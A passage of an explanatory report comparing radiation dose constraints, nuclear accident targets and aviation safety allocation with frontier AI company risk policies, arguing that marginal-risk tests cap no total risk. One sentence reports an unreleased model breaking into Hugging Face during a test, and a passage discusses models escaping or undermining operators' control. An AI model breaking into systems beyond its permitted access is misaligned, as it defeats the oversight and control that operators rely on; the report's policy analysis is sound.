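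All these sums depend on regulators keeping the linear model. *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (E&E News, March 2026) cited unnamed sources who said the NRC's draft rule would drop the model, but the published proposal kept it. If the NRC had replaced the model with a threshold, it could have dismissed most collective doses from exempt products as harmless.

The dispute matters less for capping the dose to one person. Someone who owns five exempt products that each deliver 0.01 mSv a year receives 0.05 mSv a year, however many other people own them. A regulator can compare that dose with the limit without predicting any deaths. Collective dose becomes important when the regulator must decide how much to spend on reducing doses too small for any one person to notice.

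### How long-lived releases build up

The yearly dose from a plant can rise even if its releases stay the same, because material released in earlier years can still reach people. Suppose a plant discharges a long-lived material into a lake every year. Each discharge gives neighbours who eat the fish some dose that year, less the next year as the material decays or settles into the mud, and still less the year after. The total dose that one year's discharge will eventually cause is its dose commitment. This differs from the dose a person receives over 50 years from material already inside the body, because here the material is still in the environment.

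Take a discharge that gives a neighbour 0.02 mSv in its first year and half as much in each year after that. Its dose commitment is

0.02 + 0.01 + 0.005 + … = 0.04 mSv

If the plant repeats the discharge every year, the neighbour's dose rises as follows (own calculations, in mSv).

| Year of operation | From this year's discharge | From earlier discharges | Dose in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
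| 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.0175 | 0.0375 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.01875 | 0.03875 |
| Much later | 0.02 | almost 0.02 | almost 0.04 |

The yearly dose levels off at 0.04 mSv, which is the dose commitment from one year's discharge. In the third year, the neighbour receives a first-year dose from the newest discharge, a second-year dose from the one before and a third-year dose from the oldest. A single discharge delivers these same amounts over three years. After many years of operation, the yearly dose includes all the amounts that a single discharge delivers over time, so it equals the whole commitment, provided the discharges, the environment and people's habits stay the same.

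For a dose that shrinks by a constant proportion, the level is easy to calculate. If the first-year dose is d and each later year brings a fraction r of the dose in the year before, the commitment D is

D = d ÷ (1 − r)

The next table applies this to three materials, each of which gives 0.02 mSv in its first year (own calculations).

| Dose that remains from one year to the next | Dose in the 40th year | Level it finally approaches |
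|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 mSv | 0.04 mSv |
| 90% | 0.20 mSv | 0.2 mSv |
| 99% | 0.66 mSv | 2 mSv |

An inspector who looked only at the first year would find the three plants equally harmless. With the most persistent material, the neighbour's dose would exceed a constraint of 0.3 mSv in the 17th year. It would exceed the public limit in the 69th, even with no other source nearby. Closing the plant then would lower the dose by only about 2% in the first year after closure (own calculations). In a real case, the phosphate plant at Whitehaven still dominates its neighbours' assessed dose decades after it closed.

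A regulator can avoid this by comparing the constraint with the dose commitment from one year's discharge. If the plant will certainly close after 40 years, the regulator need only add up the doses from the first 40 years after that discharge, because the yearly dose can't rise once discharges stop. Both methods require the regulator to act on a dose before anyone has received it.

Nuclear power stations release carbon-14 and tritium in normal operation. According to *14C and 3H production in LWRs*, a work from Lund University on water-cooled reactors, both contribute significantly to individual and collective doses, partly because of their relatively long half-lives. Half of any amount of tritium decays in about 12 years, and half of any amount of carbon-14 in about 5,700 years. Wind and water carry the material away, so a long half-life does not by itself keep the neighbours' dose high.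 Carbon-14 becomes part of carbon dioxide and mixes through the world's atmosphere, so much of its collective dose goes to people who live far away or have not yet been born.

The future people exposed to long-lived releases gain little from the electricity, a complaint the New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution also made about exempt waste. Their doses are also the hardest to predict, because an assessor has to guess how many people will be alive, what they will eat and how well doctors will treat cancer. This makes it particularly important for assessors of long-lived material to follow the ICRP's request and state the period over which they have added up doses.

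Sometimes an assessor can't confidently predict even the local build-up. Paragraph 261 of Publication 103 is commonly cited for a constraint of about 0.1 mSv a year on the long-lived part of the dose in such cases, but this figure should be checked against the paragraph before use. A lower constraint leaves a margin in case the material persists longer than the assessor expected.

### Allowing for growth

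The yearly dose levels off only if the practice stops growing. If an industry doubles its discharges, the level doubles too. Safety Series No. 89 allows for this in its exemption test. In Cunningham's draft, the 1 man-sievert criterion applies to the dose commitment from one year of the practice, in the year when the practice is largest. If a practice passes at that size, its collective dose should not exceed 1 man-sievert in any year (own inference from the levelling-off result).

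Sweden formerly applied similar reasoning to nuclear power. It is usually said to have capped the collective dose commitment from its reactors per unit of generating capacity, and to have chosen the cap with future worldwide growth of nuclear power in mind. This account should be checked against the Swedish regulations.

Invented figures show how such a cap works. Suppose a regulator expects the world to eventually have 10 billion people and 5,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, and wants the average person to receive no more than 0.01 mSv a year from it. The collective dose can then be at most 100,000 man-sieverts a year. Dividing this by the expected capacity gives a limit of 20 man-sieverts committed per gigawatt for each year of operation. A country with 10 gigawatts may commit 200 man-sieverts a year, or 400 if it builds another 10 (own calculations).

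A cap per gigawatt ties each operator's share to the electricity it can produce, so a company gains nothing by describing one large station as several small ones. It also lets a country set its share before most of the other plants are built. The method relies less on disputed biology than a forecast of deaths does, because the regulator uses the total dose only to calculate the population's average.

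The cap still depends on a forecast of the industry's size. If the world built 10,000 gigawatts instead of 5,000 and every plant used its full allowance, the average dose would reach 0.02 mSv, even though no operator had broken the rule. The regulator would have to notice the growth early and halve the allowance, and material already released would still be in the air. A single country can't guarantee the total, because carbon-14 from foreign reactors also reaches its citizens and other governments may set higher allowances.

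## Constraints on accidents that may never happen

Dose constraints cover doses that are expected to occur, such as those from a plant that releases tritium every year. A reactor accident may never happen, but it could give people nearby a large dose if it did. The ICRP calls such exposures potential exposures and has a separate tool for them, the risk constraint, which caps the yearly probability of death from one source. An AI catastrophe resembles a potential exposure because it, too, may never happen.

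In Publication 103, the ICRP counts procedural errors, accidents and deliberate attacks among the causes of potential exposure. Planners can often foresee errors and ordinary accidents and estimate how likely they are, but lost radioactive sources and attacks are harder to predict.

Reducing expected exposures can increase potential exposures, and vice versa. An operator that stores long-lived waste instead of releasing it lowers its neighbours' everyday dose, but keeps more material on site that an accident could spread. Frequent inspections make an accident less likely but expose the inspectors. A regulator who tightened only the dose constraint might therefore push an operator towards a greater risk of accidents.

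### From an accident to a probability of death

An assessor begins with scenarios, each a sequence of events that ends with somebody exposed. A cooling pump might fail, for instance, and then its backup. The assessor estimates the probability of each sequence, the dose it would cause and the harm from that dose, and compares the result with a standard of acceptability. Designers then improve the protection and repeat the calculation, perhaps several times. For one person, the sum is

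yearly risk of death = yearly probability of the accident × probability that the dose would be fatal

Suppose an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would give a neighbour a dose of 100 mSv. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, that dose has a 0.5% chance of killing the neighbour, so their yearly risk of dying from the accident is 0.001 × 0.005 = 0.000005, or 5 in a million (own calculation).

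The ICRP recommends a risk constraint of 1 in 100,000 a year for the public, and this accident uses half of it. For workers it recommends 2 in 10,000, based on the approximate risk of fatal cancer from 5 mSv a year, which is about the average dose in some jobs even with well-optimised protection. In principle, a risk constraint should allow about the same risk as the dose constraint for the same source. The public figure fits this reasonably well, because 1 in 100,000 is the risk from 0.2 mSv a year (own calculation), between the British figures of 0.15 and 0.3 mSv for a new plant.

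The accident in the example gives an average dose of 0.1 mSv a year, but a neighbour would actually receive either no dose or 100 mSv. In Publication 60, the ICRP allowed assessors to treat such an average as an ordinary dose only if the dose from the accident itself would stay within the dose limits. A dose of 100 mSv is a hundred times the public limit, and authorities might have to evacuate people. At still higher doses, tissue damage begins and each unit of dose may do more harm than the usual coefficient implies. The ICRP therefore suggested that rare, severe accidents may need lower risk constraints than likely, mild ones.

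A regulator can also reverse the calculation and set a maximum dose for an accident of a given probability. Under the public constraint, the maximum dose to a neighbour would be 20 mSv for an accident with a yearly probability of 1 in 100, and 200 mSv for one with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 (own calculations).

### Accidents missing from the list

In paragraph 269 of Publication 103, the ICRP urges caution over any estimate of an accident's overall probability when many different events could cause it, because nobody can be sure of having identified all the unlikely events. It says that decision-makers can often learn more by looking at probability and dose separately.

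Leaving out a possible accident always makes the total too low, whereas errors in the estimates for known accidents can make it too high or too low. Experience corrects the total slowly. If a plant's yearly probability of a serious accident were 1 in 1,000, it would have a 97% chance of running for 30 years without one (own calculation), so a clean record is weak evidence of whether the true figure is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. By contrast, surveyors who suspect that they have missed a source of everyday exposure can check by taking measurements, for example of lobsters.

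A risk constraint is more useful for comparing two designs, or for rejecting one with a known fault, than for proving that the overall risk is below a stated number.

### The limit that the ICRP did not set

Three plants that each met the public risk constraint could together expose a neighbour to a yearly risk of 3 in 100,000. In 1990, the ICRP wrote in paragraph 205 of Publication 60 that constraints on accidents are inadequate alone because a person is at risk from more than one sequence of events. Unless one sequence dominates, there must also be a limit on the total. But the ICRP did "not yet recommend" one. Seventeen years later, in Publication 103, it kept the constraints and still set no limit on the total.

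The ICRP explained in 1990 that nobody can observe the probability of an accident. Engineers calculate it for defined sequences of events, and estimating the total from all possible sequences requires further forecasting. The ICRP did say that a regulator could set a risk limit equal to the risk of death at the dose limit. For the public, this would be 5 in 100,000 a year, enough for five sources that each used their whole constraint (own calculation). Choosing a figure was therefore fairly easy, but the ICRP lacked a credible way to check whether anyone exceeded it.

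The two publications also differ on what a risk constraint covers. In 1990 the ICRP wanted a series of constraints, each for one precisely defined accident sequence, but in 2007 it tied the constraint to a source. If a plant had twenty possible accidents, each just within a limit of 1 in 100,000, its neighbours would face a total risk of about 2 in 10,000 (own calculation), yet the plant would still comply with a rule that applied to each sequence separately.

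#### Why expected deaths can mislead

Limits on individual risk do not show how many people one accident might kill. In Publication 60, the ICRP rejected basing decisions on the expected number of deaths, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by its death toll. Suppose one plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and another kills one person every ten years. Both have an expected toll of 0.1 deaths a year. The ICRP objected that this figure conceals that the first plant will have either no accident or one that kills 1,000 people. It also objected to treating frequent small accidents and rare large ones as equally bad when their expected tolls match.

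Someone who counts every death equally could accept the first objection, report the possible death tolls alongside the average, and still use the average to decide. The second objection is harder to answer, because a large accident does harm that a count of deaths leaves out, such as the contaminated land and controls on food that the ICRP mentions in Publication 103. The ICRP set out a conceptual framework for protection against such accidents in Publication 64, in 1993, and still considered it valid in 2007. In Publication 60, it preferred to measure each kind of consequence separately and weight it by importance. This makes the value judgement visible, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

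### Several reactors on one site

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets numerical targets for the total risk from accidents, but only for one site at a time. The targets are in its safety assessment principles, which its inspectors use to judge operators' safety cases. In the 2014 edition, revised in 2020, the yearly risk of any one person outside a site being killed by accidents at all its facilities combined should be no more than 1 in 10,000, with an objective of 1 in a million.

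ONR also sets targets for the total frequency of accidents at each facility in each range of dose. The targets are lower for higher doses.

| Dose to a person off the site | Highest frequency | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 mSv | Once a year | 1 in 100 a year |
| 1 to 10 mSv | 1 in 10 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| 10 to 100 mSv | 1 in 100 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| 100 to 1,000 mSv | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
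| More than 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |

If a facility reached the highest frequency in every row, someone always downwind would face a yearly risk of death of 3 in 10,000. Each of the first four rows contributes 5 in 100,000 at its top dose, and the last contributes 1 in 10,000 if every dose above 1,000 mSv is fatal (own breakdown). The wind usually blows in other directions, so ONR puts the real risk at about 1 in 100,000 in its main text and 2 in 100,000 in an annex. Between five and ten such facilities would therefore fit within the site's total (own calculation). ONR also suggests that no single class of accident at a facility should account for more than about a tenth of the frequency in any row.

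Operators often give each facility a risk quota, and ONR wants inspectors to compare the sum of the quotas with the figure for the site. In practice, inspectors mostly use the facility's targets, because few safety cases change the site's total much. A major new source of risk would require recalculating that total.

#### Everyday doses and accidents

ONR also divides a worker's risk between everyday doses and accidents. It starts from a British government framework that sets the highest tolerable risk to a worker at 1 in 1,000 a year from all causes at work. A dose at the 20 mSv limit accounts for a risk of 8 in 10,000, which leaves 2 in 10,000 for accidents. ONR allows only half of that, because accident risks to workers are hard to estimate.

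ONR adds up risks to the public less strictly. The tolerable total is 1 in 10,000, and the accident target alone allows that much. Adding the risk from everyday doses at the legal limit brings the total to 1.5 in 10,000. ONR defends this by arguing that the same neighbour is very unlikely to face both risks at their highest. That is probably true at present because doses near British sites are low, but it depends on the operators' performance rather than on the targets.

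#### When reactors fail together

Many countries judge a reactor's safety by scenarios in which its core is damaged, according to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation. If a country applies a goal based on these scenarios to each reactor separately, a site with six reactors has six allowances for risk. How much this matters depends on whether the reactors would fail together. The table assumes that each of six reactors has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a large release per year (own calculations).

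| | Reactors fail independently | One flood disables all six |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one release | 6 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of two or more | 1.5 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average number of releases a year | 6 in 100,000 | 6 in 100,000 |

The risk to a person living nearby depends mainly on the average number of releases, because under the linear model the risk from six doses is the sum of the six separate risks. A regulator can therefore add up the risks from each reactor, even if the reactors might fail together. Each reactor's figure must include accidents caused by shared events, such as floods, and by failures at neighbouring reactors. Adding up these risks does not show how large a single disaster could be. If six reactors failed together, releases that would each kill 30 people could kill 180, and studying one reactor at a time would miss this.

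In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to several reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three melted down. ONR updated its principles in response. In the resulting 2014 edition, it asks operators of sites with several facilities to plan for accidents that affect more than one at once, and to consider neighbouring sites that the same event could strike. The plans have to cover long emergencies in which damaged infrastructure keeps outside help away, and explain how the site would share its staff. Emergency exercises should involve several facilities where relevant. An operator that relies on shared or mobile equipment kept elsewhere must make sure it would arrive in time.

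The numbers for the public changed less. ONR had introduced the site's total in 2006, and the table of targets for each facility dates from 1992.

### Accidents that kill 100 people or more

For the largest accidents, ONR caps the yearly probability that accidents at a site cause 100 or more deaths, immediately or eventually. It should be no higher than 1 in 100,000, with an objective of 1 in 10 million. ONR treats the number of deaths as a stand-in for wider damage, such as cleanup costs.

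ONR's 2026 draft keeps both figures but renames the lower one the "regulatory focus level". It would no longer be an objective for operators. Inspectors would stop seeking improvements when an estimate was below that level, provided they found the estimate credible.

Most of the deaths would probably come from very small doses to very many people. At 5% per sievert, 100 deaths correspond to 2,000 man-sieverts, for example 1 mSv to each of two million people (own calculation). Assessors therefore have to make the kind of forecast that the ICRP advises against. ONR limits the forecast to deaths in the British population over 100 years. The time limit avoids guesses about the distant future. The restriction to Britain has less to do with uncertainty, and it makes a release that blows across the North Sea look less serious than one that blows inland.

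A threshold avoids averaging a disaster with the many years without one. But an accident that killed 10,000 people would count the same as one that killed 100. The target also covers only one site. If ten sites each had the highest tolerable risk, the country would face a yearly chance of about 1 in 10,000 of an accident that reaches the threshold (own calculation).

### How aviation divided its total

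Regulators of civil aircraft started from a total accident rate and divided it into shares. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers, describes how British regulators did this in the 1960s for the supersonic airliner Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of these to the aircraft's systems, such as its controls and electrics. They therefore concluded that all the systems together should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

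The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a slightly different account. It says aircraft systems were causing about four accidents per 10 million hours and the target was meant to improve on that. The two accounts differ on whether the target was set to match past performance or improve on it, but they give the same figure.

The regulators found it impractical to analyse every hazard on an aircraft and add up the results. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than 100 failure conditions that could cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share:

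1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

A failure condition here is a state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls, that several combinations of faults might produce. The designer of one system can check a failure condition against the figure of 1 in a billion without knowing how likely the other 99 are, much as the operator of one plant can use a dose constraint without knowing the doses from other plants.

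#### What made the division work

Nobody can test a system for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years of continuous flight, so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts, which are high enough to measure. If an aircraft has three independent control systems and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is 1 in a billion. But if a burst tyre disabled all three together once every million hours, the true risk would be about a thousand times higher (own example).

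Independence therefore matters more than the exact failure rates. The FAA warns that systems may not be independent in practice and asks manufacturers to check for this specifically. Manufacturers look for systems installed so close together that a fault in one could damage another, outside events such as fires and bird strikes, and shared mistakes in design or maintenance.

Regulators also refused to rely on small probabilities alone. They do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, so a manufacturer cannot meet the standard with one extremely reliable part. The previous version of the guidance, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), required designers to assume further failures on the same flight unless the combination was extremely improbable. Under the current guidance, meeting the 1 in a billion figure is not enough if experience indicates that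 the failure can happen. These rules give some protection against the accidents that the ICRP feared assessors would leave out.

The assumed number of failure conditions was the weakest part of the calculation. An aircraft with 200 conditions, each at its maximum, would have twice the intended risk. The regulators could accept a rough guess because airliners fly so many hours that excessive accident rates would show up in the records. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because service experience shows that they and fail-safe design together achieve acceptable safety. Nuclear plant operators have far less experience of severe accidents to check their estimates against.

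It also helped that one manufacturer designs the whole aircraft and a regulator examines it before it carries passengers. If two systems turn out to share a weakness, the manufacturer can redesign both. Neighbouring nuclear operators have to cooperate to do the same, and a newcomer can add to the total after the others have built their plants.

The aviation figure limits the risk per hour of flying but not the number of hours flown. If the world's airliners flew 50 million hours in a year, a rate of 1 in 10 million would allow five severe accidents from system failures. Twice as much flying would allow ten, though each flight would be just as safe (own calculations).

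## What AI risk thresholds cover today

AI companies and legislators have written risk thresholds for single models and single companies, but the main frameworks and laws set no maximum for the risk from all developers together. Aviation regulators, by contrast, started from a total risk and divided it among the parts of an aircraft.

A threshold in these documents is usually a dangerous capability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. A company tests its new models, and if one has the capability, the company must show that its safeguards are good enough. The rules cover "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that tests such models, lists twelve developers with published policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues,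 2026) draws on that comparison and reports that nine of the twelve policies include capability thresholds and eight include conditions for halting development.

### Three company frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies its thresholds to each new model or system that might reach one. It sets a High and a Critical threshold for biological and chemical weapons, for cybersecurity, and for AI that speeds up AI research. Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches the High threshold, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, the safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI does not specify what probability of severe harm would be low enough to count as "sufficiently" minimized.

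OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company classed its model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, its first model at that level. The classification depends on what Astra can do, so it would be the same whether or not other companies had similar models. OpenAI is changing its framework, however. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that the company no longer thought the framework fitted its systems. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes new safety reviews, again of OpenAI's own models, at each stage from training to public release.

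Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also assesses each model separately. The company identifies the ways a model could cause severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum capability a model would need to do so. A model reaches the cyber threshold, for example, if it can help with major attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind treats a model below every threshold as acceptable. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must reduce the remaining risk to "an acceptable level", which it does not express as a number either.

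Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes closest to adding up risks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises a Risk Report every three to six months on all the models it has released and some it uses only internally. Each report must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. However, the policy sets no maximum for that overall risk, and the reports don't cover other companies' models.

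Anthropic also makes recommendations for the whole industry, but they don't include a cap on total risk. It recommends that "a frontier developer should make a strong argument" that its own systems are unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Ten developers could each make such an argument while their combined risk remained unacceptably high. The constraint on radiation doses to research volunteers also has no limit on the total above it.

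#### A fixed baseline

All three companies define at least some thresholds by comparison with a world that has less AI. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline for misuse is a world without generative AI. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example of its baseline.

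A fixed baseline works much like the public dose limit, which covers only what regulated sources add to natural background. A developer's contribution does not shrink when a competitor builds something similar. If the companies used the same baseline throughout, someone could at least try to add up their contributions. But they may switch to a baseline that includes their competitors when they decide which safeguards a model needs.

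### Public commitments and laws

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk. Anterola and colleagues say that every frontier company has adopted these commitments. Each company sets its own thresholds, which concern severe risks "posed by a model or system". Such a threshold resembles a source constraint, except that the operator chooses it and the commitments don't relate it to any total.

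The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply. Systemic risk here means risk from a developer's own model that could spread widely, not the combined risk from every model on the market. As usually summarized, the code has each developer define levels of risk for its model and decide in advance which are acceptable. This summary should be checked against the code before use.

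California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require companies to address catastrophic risks. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws define these as risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In California the damage must come from a single incident. Both laws specify how severe an event must be but set no maximum probability, whereas Britain's target for large nuclear accidents specifies both. Without a probability, one developer's risk cannot be added to another's.

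The *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document that OpenAI (2026) published in May, shows how one company applies the Californian and European rules. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally.

The table compares the seven frameworks and laws.

| | What it restricts | Unit | How other developers' risk counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release without sufficient safeguards and, for Critical models, development | One model or system | Can justify weaker safeguards |
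| Google DeepMind | Release with more than an "acceptable" risk | One model | Can reduce the risk attributed to a release and the security it needs |
| Anthropic | No fixed level of risk, but the company must justify its risk by the benefits | All the company's main models | Can help to justify going ahead, and affects when the company must delay |
| Seoul commitments | Risks above the company's own thresholds | One model or system | Not added |
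| EU code of practice | Risks above the level the developer has accepted | One developer's model | Not added |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Poor management of risks of a catastrophic event | One developer | Not added |

### Adjusting to competitors

The companies know that total risk matters. Google DeepMind writes that its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI argued in September 2026 that global standards would help solve collective action problems, in which everybody would be better off if all held back, but each has reason not to hold back alone. None of the three companies can cap total risk by itself, so each has written rules for what to do if others take less care.

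#### Anthropic's rules on delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company, regardless of what competitors did, not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk "below acceptable levels". GovAI, an AI policy research group, notes in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that under the original policy Anthropic would have paused if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

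In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it. The company now says that the catastrophic risk to society comes from all developers together. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, Anthropic argues, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, describes the change as abandoning a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. It also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake.

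Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving models that could replace its whole research staff at a similar cost or that have helped double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
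- If every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. That is probably when the combined risk is highest, because at least two companies have very powerful models and one lacks good safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but does not commit to it. A radiation regulator, by contrast, would want tighter constraints on every plant once one operator had used up most of the limit.

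The reversal follows from Anthropic being one company among several. Unlike a regulator, it cannot order a careless operator to stop, and it argues that stopping while others continue might make matters worse. It therefore recommends that third parties oversee every frontier developer and decide whether each one's safety arguments are good enough.

#### OpenAI's rule on safeguards

OpenAI allows itself to weaken its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It reasons that such a release could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would reduce it by less. The company must first rigorously confirm the release. It may then weaken its safeguards only if doing so does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the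 other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

The last condition prevents two companies from repeatedly lowering their safeguards by citing each other, because each would have to remain more careful than the other. But it also makes OpenAI's standard depend on that of the least careful developer. Suppose safeguards were scored out of ten, with OpenAI at 8 and a competitor at 5. OpenAI could drop to 6, and if the competitor then fell to 3, OpenAI could drop to 4.

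The condition about overall risk is the closest any of the three companies comes to testing total risk. But it limits how much risk a single change may add without capping the total. Chairman Carr's defence of the NRC's exemption policy had the same weakness, because he judged each practice separately.

#### Google DeepMind's comparison

Google DeepMind may count a competitor's weak safeguards when it decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards. It may also lower the security it recommends for a model when similar models elsewhere are less well protected, because strict security slows innovation and has little social value unless the whole field adopts it.

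Google DeepMind does not list competitors' models among the factors in deciding whether to deploy a model that could automate AI research or escape human control. Treating these risks differently from misuse makes sense, because a criminal whom one model refuses to help can switch to another, while a model that undermines its operators' control is no less dangerous if a competitor has a similar one.

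### Why marginal risk does not limit the total

All three companies' rules rely on marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds given what the others already do. An assessor estimates the total risk with and without the developer, then subtracts. Under the linear model of radiation, the marginal risks from all the plants would add up to the total risk, but this need not be true of AI developers.

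An example from an online forum discussion shows how large the gap can be. Three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such AI determines the outcome, and it has a 90% chance of causing disaster. The probability that at least one developer succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, so the total risk is 0.992 × 0.9, or about 89%. The table gives the risk for smaller numbers of developers (own calculations, except the totals for two and three).

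| Developers | Total risk | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | none |
| One | 72% | 72 points |
| Two | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Three | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

If any one of the three developers withdrew, the risk would fall by less than 3 percentage points. Their marginal risks add up to less than 9 points, so about 80 points of the total are not attributed to any developer (own calculation). A regulator who approved every developer with a marginal risk below 3 points would approve all three and accept an 89% chance of disaster.

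The gap is so large because the developers are substitutes for one another and each is very likely to succeed. The gap almost disappears when the risks are small and independent. If three developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 2.97%, and removing one developer would lower it by 0.98 points (own calculations), so the marginal test would measure each developer's contribution quite well.

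Even so, it would not cap the total, because it does not limit how many developers may pass or how often. A company that would refuse to release a model adding one percentage point to the yearly risk might release one that added a tenth of a point. Ten such releases would add one point, and ten companies doing the same would add about 10 points (own calculation, treating the risks as additive). Each released model also becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

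### The case for marginal tests

The argument for marginal tests is strongest for misuse. Suppose a criminal group needs AI for an attack that would do $10 million of damage, and any of three models would work equally well. If one developer blocks the group, the group will use another model and do the same damage. The developer will have spent money on safeguards, and perhaps turned away honest customers, without protecting anyone. A marginal test therefore attributes none of the damage to any of the three developers. A test that compares each model with a world without AI would be misleading, because it would attribute the full $10 million to each developer, or $30 million in total for one attack.

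Neither set of charges adds up to the real $10 million loss. The marginal test does measure what a developer's own safeguards would change when it cannot influence the others. Each developer's safeguards would achieve nothing alone, but a rule that made all three block the group would prevent the attack and the whole loss.

Anthropic argues more broadly that a careful company's presence may lower total risk. Its research might make other companies' models safer, or it might persuade governments to act. The company's marginal risk could then be negative, and forcing it out would increase the danger. The argument is coherent, and a test that considered only the dangers of the company's own models would miss these benefits. But the benefits are hard to measure, and a company that wants to keep working has an interest in estimating them generously.

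Anthropic has set conditions on arguments from marginal risk. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. Outsiders could count those acknowledged risks toward a total, but the conditions only govern how the company explains its decision and don't limit how much risk it may add.

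The dispute depends largely on whether competitors' risk counts as background. Anthropic defines marginal risk by comparison with risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The ICRP leaves natural radiation out of its limits partly because nobody can do much about it, but it would not let a plant's operator treat the plant next door as natural background. A competitor's risk may be unavoidable for one AI company, but a government with authority over both companies can reduce either one's risk and so doesn't have that reason to accept it as given. A test of marginal risk can therefore be reasonable for a company's own decision but unsuitable as a rule for the whole industry.

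### A common minimum threshold

If companies adjust to the least careful competitor, one remedy is to hold them all to the same minimum. Anterola and colleagues propose doing this through harmonisation, which they define as a common minimum threshold with a shared way of measuring whether a model has reached it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds. Outsiders could compare and audit companies straight away, but enforcement would need a body that can impose penalties.

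#### Measuring misuse by expected harm

For misuse, the method converts each company's wording into expected yearly harm. For each kind of attack, an assessor calculates

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The assessor does this once for a world without AI and once with the model, then adds up the differences over all kinds of attack. The assessor multiplies that total by a factor for how widely the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model that the public can use through the company's servers, less than 1 for one restricted to trusted users, and possibly more than 1 for one that anybody can download and modify.

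Suppose criminals attempt one kind of attack 1,000 times a year, and each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding and causing $5 million of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model raised this to 1,500 attempts with a 3% chance of success, the expected harm would rise by $125 million to $225 million. If restricting the model to trusted users multiplied the added harm by 0.2, the model would add only $25 million (own example).

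Many attacks have several stages and succeed only if every stage does. The method therefore multiplies together the chance of success at each stage, given that the earlier stages succeeded. An attacker with an 80% chance at each of five stages would succeed about a third of the time (own calculation).

#### What the comparison found

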